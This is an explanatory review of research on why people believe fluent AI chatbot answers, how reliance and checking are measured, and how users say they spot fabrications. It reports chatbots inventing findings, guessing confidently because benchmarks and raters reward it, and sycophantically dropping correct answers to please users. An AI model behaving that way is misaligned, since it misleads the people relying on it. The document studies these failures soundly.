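# Why people trust fluent AI answers, and how their checking differs from what they report

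## Fabricated answers, reliance and how both are measured

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in polished prose, but some of what they write is false. A hallucination, or fabricated answer, is a plausible AI output that is false or that its sources do not support. Researchers study what people do when they get such an answer, and how closely their behavior matches what they report.

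In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in April 2026 to summarise an academic paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper, *Rhyme and reason* (2018), is a qualitative study of poems about environmental change that members of two community groups in Manchester and Bristol wrote in workshops. The study did not test memory, the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper, and the summary also gave the wrong year of publication.

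He caught the error only because the paper was his, and he could not have detected it from the summary alone. The summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and he writes that a number like 27% is "the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked".

He has come across fewer outright inventions since then. References to nonexistent papers have more or less stopped, and the usual fault now is an overclaim, in which the source is real but the summary overstates it, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. Overclaims fall under the second half of the definition, output that its sources do not support. They are probably harder to notice than a made-up reference, since anyone who looks for the source will find it, and it will be on the right subject.

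Researchers disagree on how broadly to define "hallucination". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the term for confident errors. They argue that plausibility excludes almost nothing, because current models write fluently by default, and that a wrong answer stated with confidence gives the reader no cue to check it. Their definition excludes a wrong date given as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912", while the broader definition includes it and so leaves open whether hedged wording protects readers. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, separates hallucinations from human misinformation because no belief or intent to deceive lies behind them. Shao also considers the claim that their fluent, authoritative tone is persuasive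 speculative until someone tests it.

### Why false answers read like true ones

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns from a very large body of text which strings of words are probable. Models make few mistakes in reproducing patterns in that text, such as spelling or the style of a scientific abstract, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were well-formed dates in the requested format, but the correct date is in autumn.

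Kalai and colleagues relate generating text to an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting if a statement counts as valid when the model assigns it more than a certain probability. They prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it missorts statements, less some terms that are small in cases like birthdays. So the model will generate false statements where nothing in the training text separates them from true ones. For arbitrary facts, the argument also gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

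That bound applies to a model fresh from its first round of training, and a model could escape it by always replying "I don't know", since it would then make no errors. Later training could in principle get models to give that reply when it is appropriate. It often fails to, which Kalai and colleagues blame on grading. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. The human ratings that steer later training can also reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance.

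Older language models often produced nonsense, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) recounts, and nonsense is easy to detect. The newest models err less often. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, publishes a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge a question requires. The lowest rate on its leaderboard in November 2025 was 28%. On a later version of the test, the firm's *All evaluations* lists a lowest rate of 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. The comparison is rough because the test changed, but the decline fits Illingworth's experience. He warns that people who meet fewer mistakes stop looking for them.

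### Doubting an answer, checking it and using it

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish several parts of how a reader responds to a fabricated answer. They focus on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's service bot or a hospital's medical assistant, but little research exists on those, so most of the studies they review concern AI help with searches, quizzes and similar tasks.

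Blanchard and colleagues define skepticism as recognising that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error, and they want researchers to record the attempt and the success separately. Reliance is letting the AI's answer determine one's own answer or decision.

People can doubt an answer without checking it, check it without finding the error, or find the error and still rely on the answer. Suppose several people receive the summary with the 27% in it. One is skeptical of the figure, which seems odd for a paper about poetry workshops, but puts it in her talk without verifying it. Another opens the paper, reads the abstract, sees nothing about memory and assumes that the number must come from the results. He has verified the summary but missed the error. A third reads the whole paper and discovers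 that the finding does not exist, but leaves it on the slide because the talk begins in five minutes. A fourth distrusts all AI summaries and throws this one away unread. That person avoids the error without having found it, and would have thrown away an accurate summary too.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish two kinds of skepticism. Output-based skepticism is triggered by something in the answer, such as an implausible claim or a conflict with what the reader already knows. Category-based skepticism comes from knowing that a type of content, such as numbers, citations or medical guidance, is error-prone or high-stakes. This second kind matters for fluent falsehoods because it doesn't require a visible flaw. Whether it works in practice is unknown, because none of the studies in the review varied the content category to test this.

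Their table of 18 studies shows how little of this process researchers have observed. All 18 examine reliance, and 10 examine nothing else. Six also examine verification and two also examine skepticism, but none covers all three. The evidence on skepticism is indirect, because those two experiments recorded disagreement with the AI, the accuracy of decisions and the depth of people's searches. When an experiment records only the final decision, researchers cannot tell whether a drop in reliance after a warning means that people doubted more, checked more or checked better.

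### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer. Its rate is P(accept | AI wrong), the probability that the user accepts the answer given that the AI is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting a right answer, and its rate is P(reject | AI right). Researchers have paid more attention to overreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments designed to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, and found that 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance.

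The most common measure in their review, which 16 of the 22 used, was how often the final decision was correct. This measure can overstate how well people judge the AI's answers. A user who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without having judged any of them. Rates of agreement with the AI, or of switching to its answer, have a related weakness because they don't account for whether the AI was right.

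Users may also agree with an AI because they already thought the same thing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's. Experiments use different denominators, which makes their percentages hard to compare. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, underreliance was 3.9% and overreliance 1.7%. But the overreliance figure is a share of only the cases in which the humans started out correct, so it omits people who had no answer and accepted a wrong one from the AI. People who ask a chatbot about something unfamiliar usually start without an answer.

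Neither error rate is enough by itself, because a user can push either one to zero by rejecting everything or accepting everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, combines them. Let H be the share of true answers that a user accepts and F the share of false answers that the user accepts. F is then the overreliance rate, and 1 − H is the underreliance rate. Two quantities follow:

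- discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. (A proportion of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which uses the same d′ formula to score how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, gets round this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials.)

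The formulas are based on a model in which each answer seems more or less sound to the reader, true answers seem sounder on average, and the reader accepts any answer that seems sounder than some threshold. Discrimination is the distance between how sound true and false answers seem on average. It is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. Response bias is the position of the threshold. It is negative for someone who tends to accept answers and positive for someone who tends to reject them, regardless of whether the answers are true.

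Suppose a user accepts 90% of true answers and 70% of false ones. The user then sees a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, and acceptance falls to 80% for true answers and 55% for false ones.

| | True answers accepted (H) | False answers accepted (F) | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 90% | 70% | 1.282 | 0.524 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| After the warning | 80% | 55% | 0.842 | 0.126 | 0.72 | −0.48 |

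The user has become warier without getting better at telling true answers from false ones. Overreliance has fallen from 70% to 55%, which an experimenter who measured nothing else would report as a success, but underreliance has doubled from 10% to 20%, and discrimination is, if anything, slightly lower.

Whether the warning helps depends on how often the chatbot is right. After the warning, this user rejects 10 more of every 100 true answers and 15 more of every 100 false ones. If the two mistakes count equally, the user makes more correct decisions after the warning only when fewer than 60% of the answers are true. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, correct decisions fall from 84% to 76.5%. The 60% threshold rises when accepting a false answer does more harm than rejecting a true one, as with a drug dose. Still, general wariness helps less as the system becomes more accurate.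 Blanchard and colleagues judge the evidence for general warnings weak and mixed, and the evidence for source citations more reliable.

Such shifts also happen in the other direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. The experimenters chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the photographs and specifications pointed to the same price, so agreement between the two did not indicate whether the advice was right. Participants who could see the agreement still followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing disagreement did not change their decisions.

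Few experiments on chatbots report discrimination and response bias separately. Blanchard and colleagues' table lists them as the outcome for only one of its 18 experiments, a quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin.

These measures make it possible to compare what people say about their own caution with what they do, and the two may differ in three ways. First, people say that they check what a chatbot tells them, but they may not open the source. Second, they name the cues they rely on, but other cues may be influencing them. A cue is any feature of an answer that a reader uses to judge its truth, such as its length, its tone or a precise percentage, and the cues that influence readers may have little to do with whether the answer is true. Third, people may check a source and still miss the error, like the reader who opened *Rhyme and reason*, looked at the abstract and kept the 27%.

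## Why people tend to believe fluent statements

Most explanations for why people believe smooth, confident statements come from psychology experiments on trivia, lies and financial advice that predate chatbots. Psychologists attribute the belief to ease of reading, trust in machines, the speaker's apparent confidence or a habit of taking others at their word. People may also have a good reason to accept an answer unchecked, because checking takes time and most answers are right.

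### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easy a statement feels to take in. It differs from linguistic fluency, which is how polished and natural a text reads. For example, a well-written paragraph about tax law can still feel hard to take in.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. Some appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easier-to-read ones true more often. A statement's color has no bearing on whether it is true, so the ease of reading must have influenced their judgments.

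Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) describes a 1977 experiment in which Hasher and colleagues had people rate 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The more often participants had seen a statement, the more confident they were that it was true, even when it was false. The effect of repetition is about half a standard deviation on average, compared with about an eighth for color in Reber and Schwarz's experiment. In another experiment, seeing a portrait of the singer Nick Cave made some people more likely to accept that he was alive and others more likely to accept that he was dead. This kind of ease makes people more inclined to judge a statement true, but doesn't help them tell true statements from false ones.

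In *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* (2009), Alter and Oppenheimer reviewed the many ways of making information easy to process and found that they affect judgments similarly. Schwarz's explanation is that ease feels the same whatever causes it. People notice the feeling but not its source, and they use it to answer whatever question they have in mind, such as whether others believe a claim. Weaver and colleagues had participants watch a group discussion and estimate how many people shared an opinion voiced in it. The estimate was 57% when participants heard the opinion once, 67% when one speaker voiced it three times, and 72% when three speakers voiced it.

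People can also fail to check a claim against what they know when it is easy to read. When experimenters ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although most of them know that the Ark was Noah's. Song and Schwarz printed the question in an easy or a difficult font, after warning participants that some questions might be faulty. With the easy font, 88% of participants missed the error, compared with 52% with the difficult font.

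Of the classic experiments, this one most closely resembles a reader missing a fabricated detail in a fluent answer. Researchers had also reported a related effect, that difficult fonts helped people solve trick maths problems, but Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled 17 studies of it in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) and found no benefit.

According to Schwarz, the ease of processing a statement stops influencing people once they attribute it to something irrelevant, such as the font. Ease also has more influence when it varies from one statement to the next than when each participant sees only easy or only difficult material. Someone who reads chatbot answers all day sees prose that is almost always polished, so the ease of any single answer may influence them less than it would in an experiment that mixes easy and difficult statements.

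Using ease as a cue is not always a mistake. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue from Bayes' theorem that ease is a reliable sign of truth as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. Familiar statements are easy to process, and most of them would then be true. In general:

P(true | easy) / P(false | easy) = [P(easy | true) / P(easy | false)] × [P(true) / P(false)]

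The first ratio on the right measures cue validity, which is how well a cue actually separates true statements from false ones. If 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones are easy to process, a statement with even odds of being true has odds of 3 to 2 once the reader finds it easy to process. If a chatbot's true and false answers are equally easy to read, the ratio is 1, and ease of reading doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

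People can also learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. In an experiment by Unkelbach, some participants first saw a series of statements in which all the easy-to-read ones were false. Afterwards, they judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy-to-read ones. Users who repeatedly catch chatbots making fluent but false statements might likewise come to distrust fluency.

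### Belief by default, or constant vigilance

According to Levine's (2014) truth-default theory, people passively presume that others are honest, and the possibility of deceit usually doesn't cross their minds. He cites a study by Clare in which participants heard true and false statements in interviews they took part in or watched on video, and listed their thoughts. When nobody had first raised the question of honesty, fewer than 5% mentioned it.

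People believe what they are told by default until something makes them suspicious. Levine's triggers for suspicion include a motive to deceive, a dishonest manner, contradictions in the message, conflict with what the listener knows, and a warning from a third party. A suspicious listener examines the message but needs more evidence to conclude that it is deceptive. Without that evidence, the listener eventually goes back to believing.

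Levine considers the default useful because most communication is honest. In the model he uses, accuracy is the share of honest messages times the rate at which people judge them correctly, plus the same product for lies. The formula also works for AI answers. Before the warning, the user in the earlier example was correct 84% of the time with a chatbot that is right nine times in ten. If only half the answers were true, the same user would be correct 60% of the time. An experiment that plants errors in half of a chatbot's answers will therefore understate how accurate a trusting user is in everyday use.

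Levine's theory is about honesty, however, and he counts a wrong message as honest if it has no deceptive purpose. Most fabricated answers are honest in this sense, so applying the theory to them extends it. If the extension is sound, most of the triggers for suspicion are missing. A chatbot has no obvious motive to deceive and no shifty manner, and a short answer seldom contradicts itself. The remaining triggers are warnings and conflicts with what the reader already knows, but people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

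Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people constantly monitor what others tell them, mostly without being aware of it, much as pedestrians in a crowd keep track of each other's paths. They reject the idea that people trust by default, pointing out that someone who did would already need to be vigilant to recognise when to be suspicious.

Sperber and colleagues also dispute the best-known evidence for automatic belief. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had people learn supposed Hopi words from statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted when the word FALSE appeared tended to remember the statement as true, as though they had believed it on reading it and missed the chance to correct themselves. Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star,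 so participants had no reason to be vigilant. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance.

That result weakens the case for automatic belief, but it does not show whether Levine or Sperber is right, because Clare's participants may have been vigilant without having any conscious thoughts to write down. In *The evolution of testimony*, however, Michaelian uses research on lie detection to defend a view of communication that gives trust a larger role. Levine cites an average accuracy of 54% in detecting lies, barely better than guessing.

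Sperber and colleagues argue that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, and that the main danger in communication is deceit. Vigilance that evolved mainly to detect liars may work poorly on a source that makes mistakes without trying to deceive.

### Confident advisers and trusted machines

In three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks given a 70% chance rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. The advisers gave estimates for 24 stocks, according to Wake Forest University (2001), and two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

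The students also thought that the more confident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct judgments. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

People stop making this assumption when they can see the adviser's mistakes. In the first of two studies in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), participants gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings. Stanciu and Fiser cite similar results in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*. But in Sah and colleagues' second study, where feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People using a chatbot are usually in that position, since checking an answer takes work. *Unconvinced but Persuaded*, a related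 paper on the two studies, adds that people sought feedback less often when advisers sounded confident.

People may also believe an answer because a machine gave it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flying task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations when fully reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. Chatbot users seldom have a fully reliable source beside the answer to check it against.

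In *The MAIN Model* (2008), the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described the machine heuristic, which is people's tendency to assume that something is objective and unbiased when they notice that a machine selected or produced it. Sundar and Kim found in *Machine Heuristic* (2019) that people who held this belief more strongly were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. If the heuristic applies to chatbots, people should find the same text more credible when it is attributed to an AI than when it is attributed to a person. It may not apply very well, since chatbots talk like people and have a reputation for making things up.

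### Why the usual ways of judging a source fail

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus (2025) examines five ways readers judge a claim from an unfamiliar source and argues that none works properly for chatbots.

Readers believe established authorities, but Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one because it has a model of what people write, not of the world they write about. He considers a counterexample, a version of GPT that learned from records of the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that this model was trained only on Othello moves, while a chatbot's answer about Othello also depends on the rest of its training text, including commentary on the Shakespeare play.

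Readers also trust people who write like experts. Someone who has learned to talk like a physicist has usually picked up some physics, so a person's style is a fair sign of what they know. A chatbot can write in the same style whether or not the content is right.

Readers can still reject an answer if its content is implausible. ChatGPT told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and anyone can see that two of those names don't match. A plausible answer is harder to interpret. People usually make clear whether they are asserting something or guessing, but Magnus argues that a chatbot's wording doesn't provide this information.

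Readers can also test a source on subjects they already know and, if it does well, trust it on others. This can fail with ChatGPT, which gave Magnus a fairly good account of the argument from inductive risk, a topic philosophers have discussed widely, but got the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis completely wrong. Finally, readers can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, adds little, and he sees no point in including a chatbot among more traditional sources.

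The argument about authority seems the weakest. Magnus's test case worked with ChatGPT 3.5 through 2023, and hallucination rates have fallen since. A record of being almost always right can justify believing a source, whatever kind of model it uses. Magnus anticipates this reply and doubts that any single figure can describe a chatbot's reliability, because developers keep changing the models and accuracy varies with the topic and the prompt.

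Repeating a question also helps more than he acknowledges. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different dates for the same birthday, which would have alerted anyone who asked twice. But repetition wouldn't reveal an error that the model makes every time. His point about style is stronger, because it requires only that a chatbot write equally well when it is right and when it is wrong. He doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots cannot be trusted, since readers may have other methods and can combine these five.

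### Why people may misreport what moved them

If readers feel ease without knowing where it came from, they are unlikely to mention it when asked how they judged an answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued more generally that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

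Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. The explanation is correct when that cause happens to be the real one.

Smith and Miller objected in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that this claim was too sweeping and hard to test. Many of the experiments compared groups under different conditions, so a participant who saw only one condition could not know how she would have behaved in the other. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task, but that the explanations they give afterwards are less reliable.

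Newell and Shanks questioned the stocking experiment in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). Shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and compared each with the one before. Position would then have affected the choice only through the order of inspection, and a shopper who denied choosing by position would not clearly have been wrong.

Even if these objections are right, users may misjudge how much an odd number or a missing source affected their belief, and wrongly think that the ease of the prose had no effect. They can probably say accurately that they noticed the number or the missing source. Remarks made while reading an answer should therefore be better evidence than a later questionnaire. This does not explain why people would overstate how often they check. Opening a source is an action they can remember, so a more likely cause is poor memory or a wish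 to seem careful.

### When skipping the check is reasonable

Sperber and colleagues remark that whether it pays to be vigilant about other people's competence depends on the cost and reliability of vigilance. For a single AI answer, the same idea gives a simple rule. Check only if

P(error) × P(check finds it) × loss > cost of checking

where the loss is the harm from using a wrong answer, in the same units as the cost.

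Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, and that a check takes two minutes and finds 60% of errors. If using a wrong answer would waste 30 minutes, the check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 30 = 0.9 minutes on average, which is less than the two minutes it takes, so it is not worth doing. If a wrong answer would waste 200 minutes, the check saves 6 minutes on average and is worth doing. The check breaks even when a wrong answer would waste about 67 minutes.

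Over 100 answers, if each undetected error wastes 30 minutes, a user who never checks loses about 150 minutes. A user who checks every answer spends 200 minutes checking and loses another 60 to the two errors they miss.

The break-even loss rises as chatbots improve, reaching about 333 minutes at a 1% error rate. It also rises when errors are hard to find, as overclaims probably are. If the check finds only 20% of errors, the break-even loss at a 5% error rate is 200 minutes.

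People who accept an answer unchecked are therefore not necessarily gullible or lazy, but they can apply the rule with the wrong numbers. Few users know the error rate for their kind of question, and fluent, confident prose may lead them to underestimate it. Someone who thinks the rate is 1% when it is 5% will skip the check even with 200 minutes at stake. Users may also leave out losses that fall on someone else, such as a patient or a client.

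Users can do better than treating all answers alike if they have valid cues, meaning signs that an answer is more likely to be wrong. For example, if an odd statistic in an answer raises the chance of error to 20%, checking it saves 3.6 minutes on average, even when only 30 minutes are at stake. If the cue is invalid, the user spends the same time checking answers that are no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

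### What each account predicts

Most of these theories were about something other than chatbots, so the predictions in the table are extrapolations.

| Account | Wording | Incentives for accuracy | Warnings | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | Easier text gains belief, true or false | Help if they make readers analyse the content | Work best when they identify the source of the ease | People who have learned that easy text is often false rely on ease less |
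| Truth-default theory | Matters little unless it triggers suspicion | Do little unless they trigger suspicion | Raise suspicion, which fades without evidence | People who know the topic notice more conflicts |
| Epistemic vigilance | Matters less than content and source | Increase scrutiny | Lower trust in sources said to be incompetent | People with more at stake scrutinise more |
| Confidence heuristic | Confident text gains belief and discourages checking | Help when finding out the truth is cheap | Work best when they show actual mistakes | Some people are more drawn to confidence |
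| Automation bias and machine heuristic | Matters less than knowing that a machine wrote it | Help if users consult other information | Help if they weaken the belief that machines are objective | People who think machines objective accept more |
| Cost-of-checking rule | Matters only through the estimated chance of error | Increase checking as the loss grows | Increase checking if they raise that estimate | People who can check cheaply and well check more |

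Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018), in *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, found that people's judgments of truth depend on both how easily they process a statement and what explicit advice they receive about it. A warning may therefore reduce belief without removing the effect of fluency. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary of his own theory, Levine recalls that participants in his first experiment still leaned towards belief after the experimenters had made them highly suspicious.

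In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who preferred the overconfident adviser tended to score higher on right-wing authoritarianism and, surprisingly, on need for cognition, which measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. If that result holds for chatbots, users who enjoy effortful thinking will not necessarily be more likely to resist a confident falsehood.

The accounts differ most in what they predict about incentives. Under the cost-of-checking rule, people who stand to lose more from an error should check more, if a check is available and likely to work. If experimenters pay for accuracy and offer an easy check, but participants don't check more, then either they misjudge the chance of error or, as Levine would expect, they never think to check.

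## How users say they spot fabricated answers

Chatbot users tend to say they caught a fabricated answer either because something in it looked wrong or because they compared it with another source. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) reports both kinds of account from 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university. The students described in writing which hallucinations they had encountered, how they identified them and why they thought language models hallucinate.

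The researchers split the answers into short comments and sorted these by theme. The question about identifying hallucinations yielded 96 usable comments, of which 46% described some form of verification. Of these, 70% described consulting another source, such as the professor's slides or a textbook, or running code to see whether it worked. The other 30% described going back to the same model to repeat the question or to ask for more detail, a source or how confident it was.

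The remaining 54% of comments described judging the answer directly. In slightly under half of these, students found the answer illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. In nearly a fifth, they found it too long, too detailed, too general or off the point. One student distrusted "over explaining something simple, using big words to make it seem intelligent". Others mentioned missing sources or odd behavior, such as repetition, constant agreement and losing track of a long chat.

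These percentages are shares of comments, not of students. A student who named three signs and one check contributed four comments, so we can't conclude that 46% of the students check. The percentages also don't support Shoufan and Esmaeil's claim that most students rely on intuition, because a student who described a sign may also have described a check. The question was about how students identify hallucinations, not how often, so a check someone made once counts as much as a habit. The students also submitted their answers under their own names on a course website, which gave them a reason to appear careful.

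### Checking only what looks wrong

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people between December 2024 and January 2025. They recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 94% of the respondents lived in Germany or Switzerland. Five had never used a language model, so the results cover the other 187. Of these, 82% knew about hallucinations. When asked whether they had encountered one, 68% said they had, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure.

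Of the people who had encountered a hallucination, 58% said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content. That category is loose, since one respondent described the answers as "inconsistent or simply wrong", and one of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students called answers "clearly incorrect". Readers can look for inconsistencies, but whether an answer is wrong is what they are trying to find out, and anyone who can see that at a glance must already know something about the subject.

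Of the respondents, 38% said they always verify answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter said that whether they check depends on what would happen if the answer were wrong. One checks only answers that "seem wrong or unclear to me". People who work this way use warning signs to decide what to check, so they don't check false answers that look sound.

Another respondent said they were more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed more illogical. This is close to the cost-of-checking rule, except that the respondent judges the chance of error by how illogical the answer seems. They will underestimate that chance when a fabrication is fluent.

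Some respondents said that they always verify output, but also that they rely uncritically on summaries. Perhaps it doesn't occur to them that a summary can contain new claims. But one of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students found made-up statistics and references in a model's summary of a scientific paper.

### What each sign can catch

Some hallucinations used to be obvious, but not everyone took them for errors. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and colleagues (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, and interviewed them about the nonsense it produced. Participants who had studied computer science or regularly used such models thought the nonsense was an error, while novices thought the model was acting of its own accord. The program had seemed soothing and polite, but now it struck people as alien or even hostile.

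Illogical content is still a useful sign when the flaw is in the answer itself. A reader can notice a sum that doesn't add up or, in Magnus's example, a thesis supposedly named after three philosophers whose names don't match it. But a false statement can be consistent with the rest of the answer, as most invented birthdays, page numbers and percentages are.

Unexpected content is a less dependable sign, because an error that agrees with what the reader already believes causes no surprise. Someone who thought that poetry improves memory would have seen nothing odd in the 27% that Claude attributed to Illingworth's paper. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite research in which people's prior beliefs affected their trust more than verifiable evidence did. They infer that students may catch the hallucinations that contradict their expectations and accept the ones that fit.

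Surprise can also lead people to reject correct answers. Suppose a reader holds true beliefs on 80 of 100 questions and false beliefs on the other 20, and rejects any answer that conflicts with them. A chatbot answers 90% of each set correctly. The reader rejects its 8 wrong answers in the first set and its 18 right answers in the second, along with either of the 2 wrong answers in the second that doesn't repeat the reader's own mistake. In total, the reader rejects 18 right answers and 8 to 10 wrong ones. This is a risk whenever the chatbot is more accurate than the reader on a subject, which is often why the reader asked. A reader who checks surprising answers instead of rejecting them loses only the time spent checking.

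The students distrusted answers that were too long or too general. Padding may hide a weak claim, a vague answer may mean that the model had little information to draw on, and an irrelevant one suggests that it misread the question. These signs don't help users spot a short, specific fabrication such as the 27% figure, and experiments are needed to test whether longer answers are wrong more often.

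When an answer has no source, readers have to find one themselves, though many true answers come without sources. Answers that do cite sources are only slightly more reassuring. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 31% of the answers had sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems.

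Sourcing can also get worse while accuracy improves. The Conway Daily Sun's *Two-thirds of workers don't always check what AI tells them* (2026) describes an analysis by the company Oumi of AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. The summaries were accurate 91% of the time with Google's Gemini 3 model, up from 85% with Gemini 2. But in 56% of them the cited source did not support the answer, compared with 37% a year earlier. An unsupported answer may still be true, but a reader who only checks that a source is listed learns very little. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were made up or irrelevant, and trusted the answers less after looking up the references.

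Odd behavior is mostly useful as a warning sign in longer conversations. A model that repeats itself or forgets what the user said may well be producing errors, but someone who asks one question and reads one reply won't see this. Constant agreement is worth noticing when the user has suggested the answer. One student found that the model adopted the worked solutions the student supplied, even wrong ones.

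### Asking the same model again

Repeating a question works best when the model is guessing, because guesses vary, as DeepSeek-V3's birthday answers did. But if a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, a user who has received that answer has only a 20% chance of seeing a different one by asking once more, and a 36% chance by asking twice more. Matching answers therefore show that the model is consistent, not that it is right. If the answers differ, the user can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which.

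Another problem with repeating the question in the same chat is that the model's earlier answer is part of the text it responds to. Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students described models that kept returning to the same faulty solution. Others encountered the opposite problem, sycophancy, where the model goes along with whatever the user says. A sycophantic model may apologise and withdraw a correct answer, so testing answers by objecting to them can leave a user worse off.

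The students' other questions to the model have similar limits. Asking it to elaborate produces an explanation, and Shoufan and Esmaeil cite an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which explanations made people trust an AI more whether or not it was correct. Asking for a source helps only if the user opens it, and one student who asked received sources that didn't exist. If a student asks how confident the model is, the answer comes from the same model, and Ryser and colleagues doubt that language models can reliably indicate their own uncertainty.

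Woollacott (2026) reports in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* that some business leaders use one AI to check another. This is probably better than asking the same model again, because a second model isn't bound by the first one's answer. But models learn from much of the same text, so they may share errors.

Checking other sources works better, though how much it helps depends on the error. A search can show within seconds that a reference doesn't exist, but noticing that an answer overstates a paper's findings may take a close reading of the paper. Some questions, such as whether an essay's argument is convincing, may have no answer to look up.

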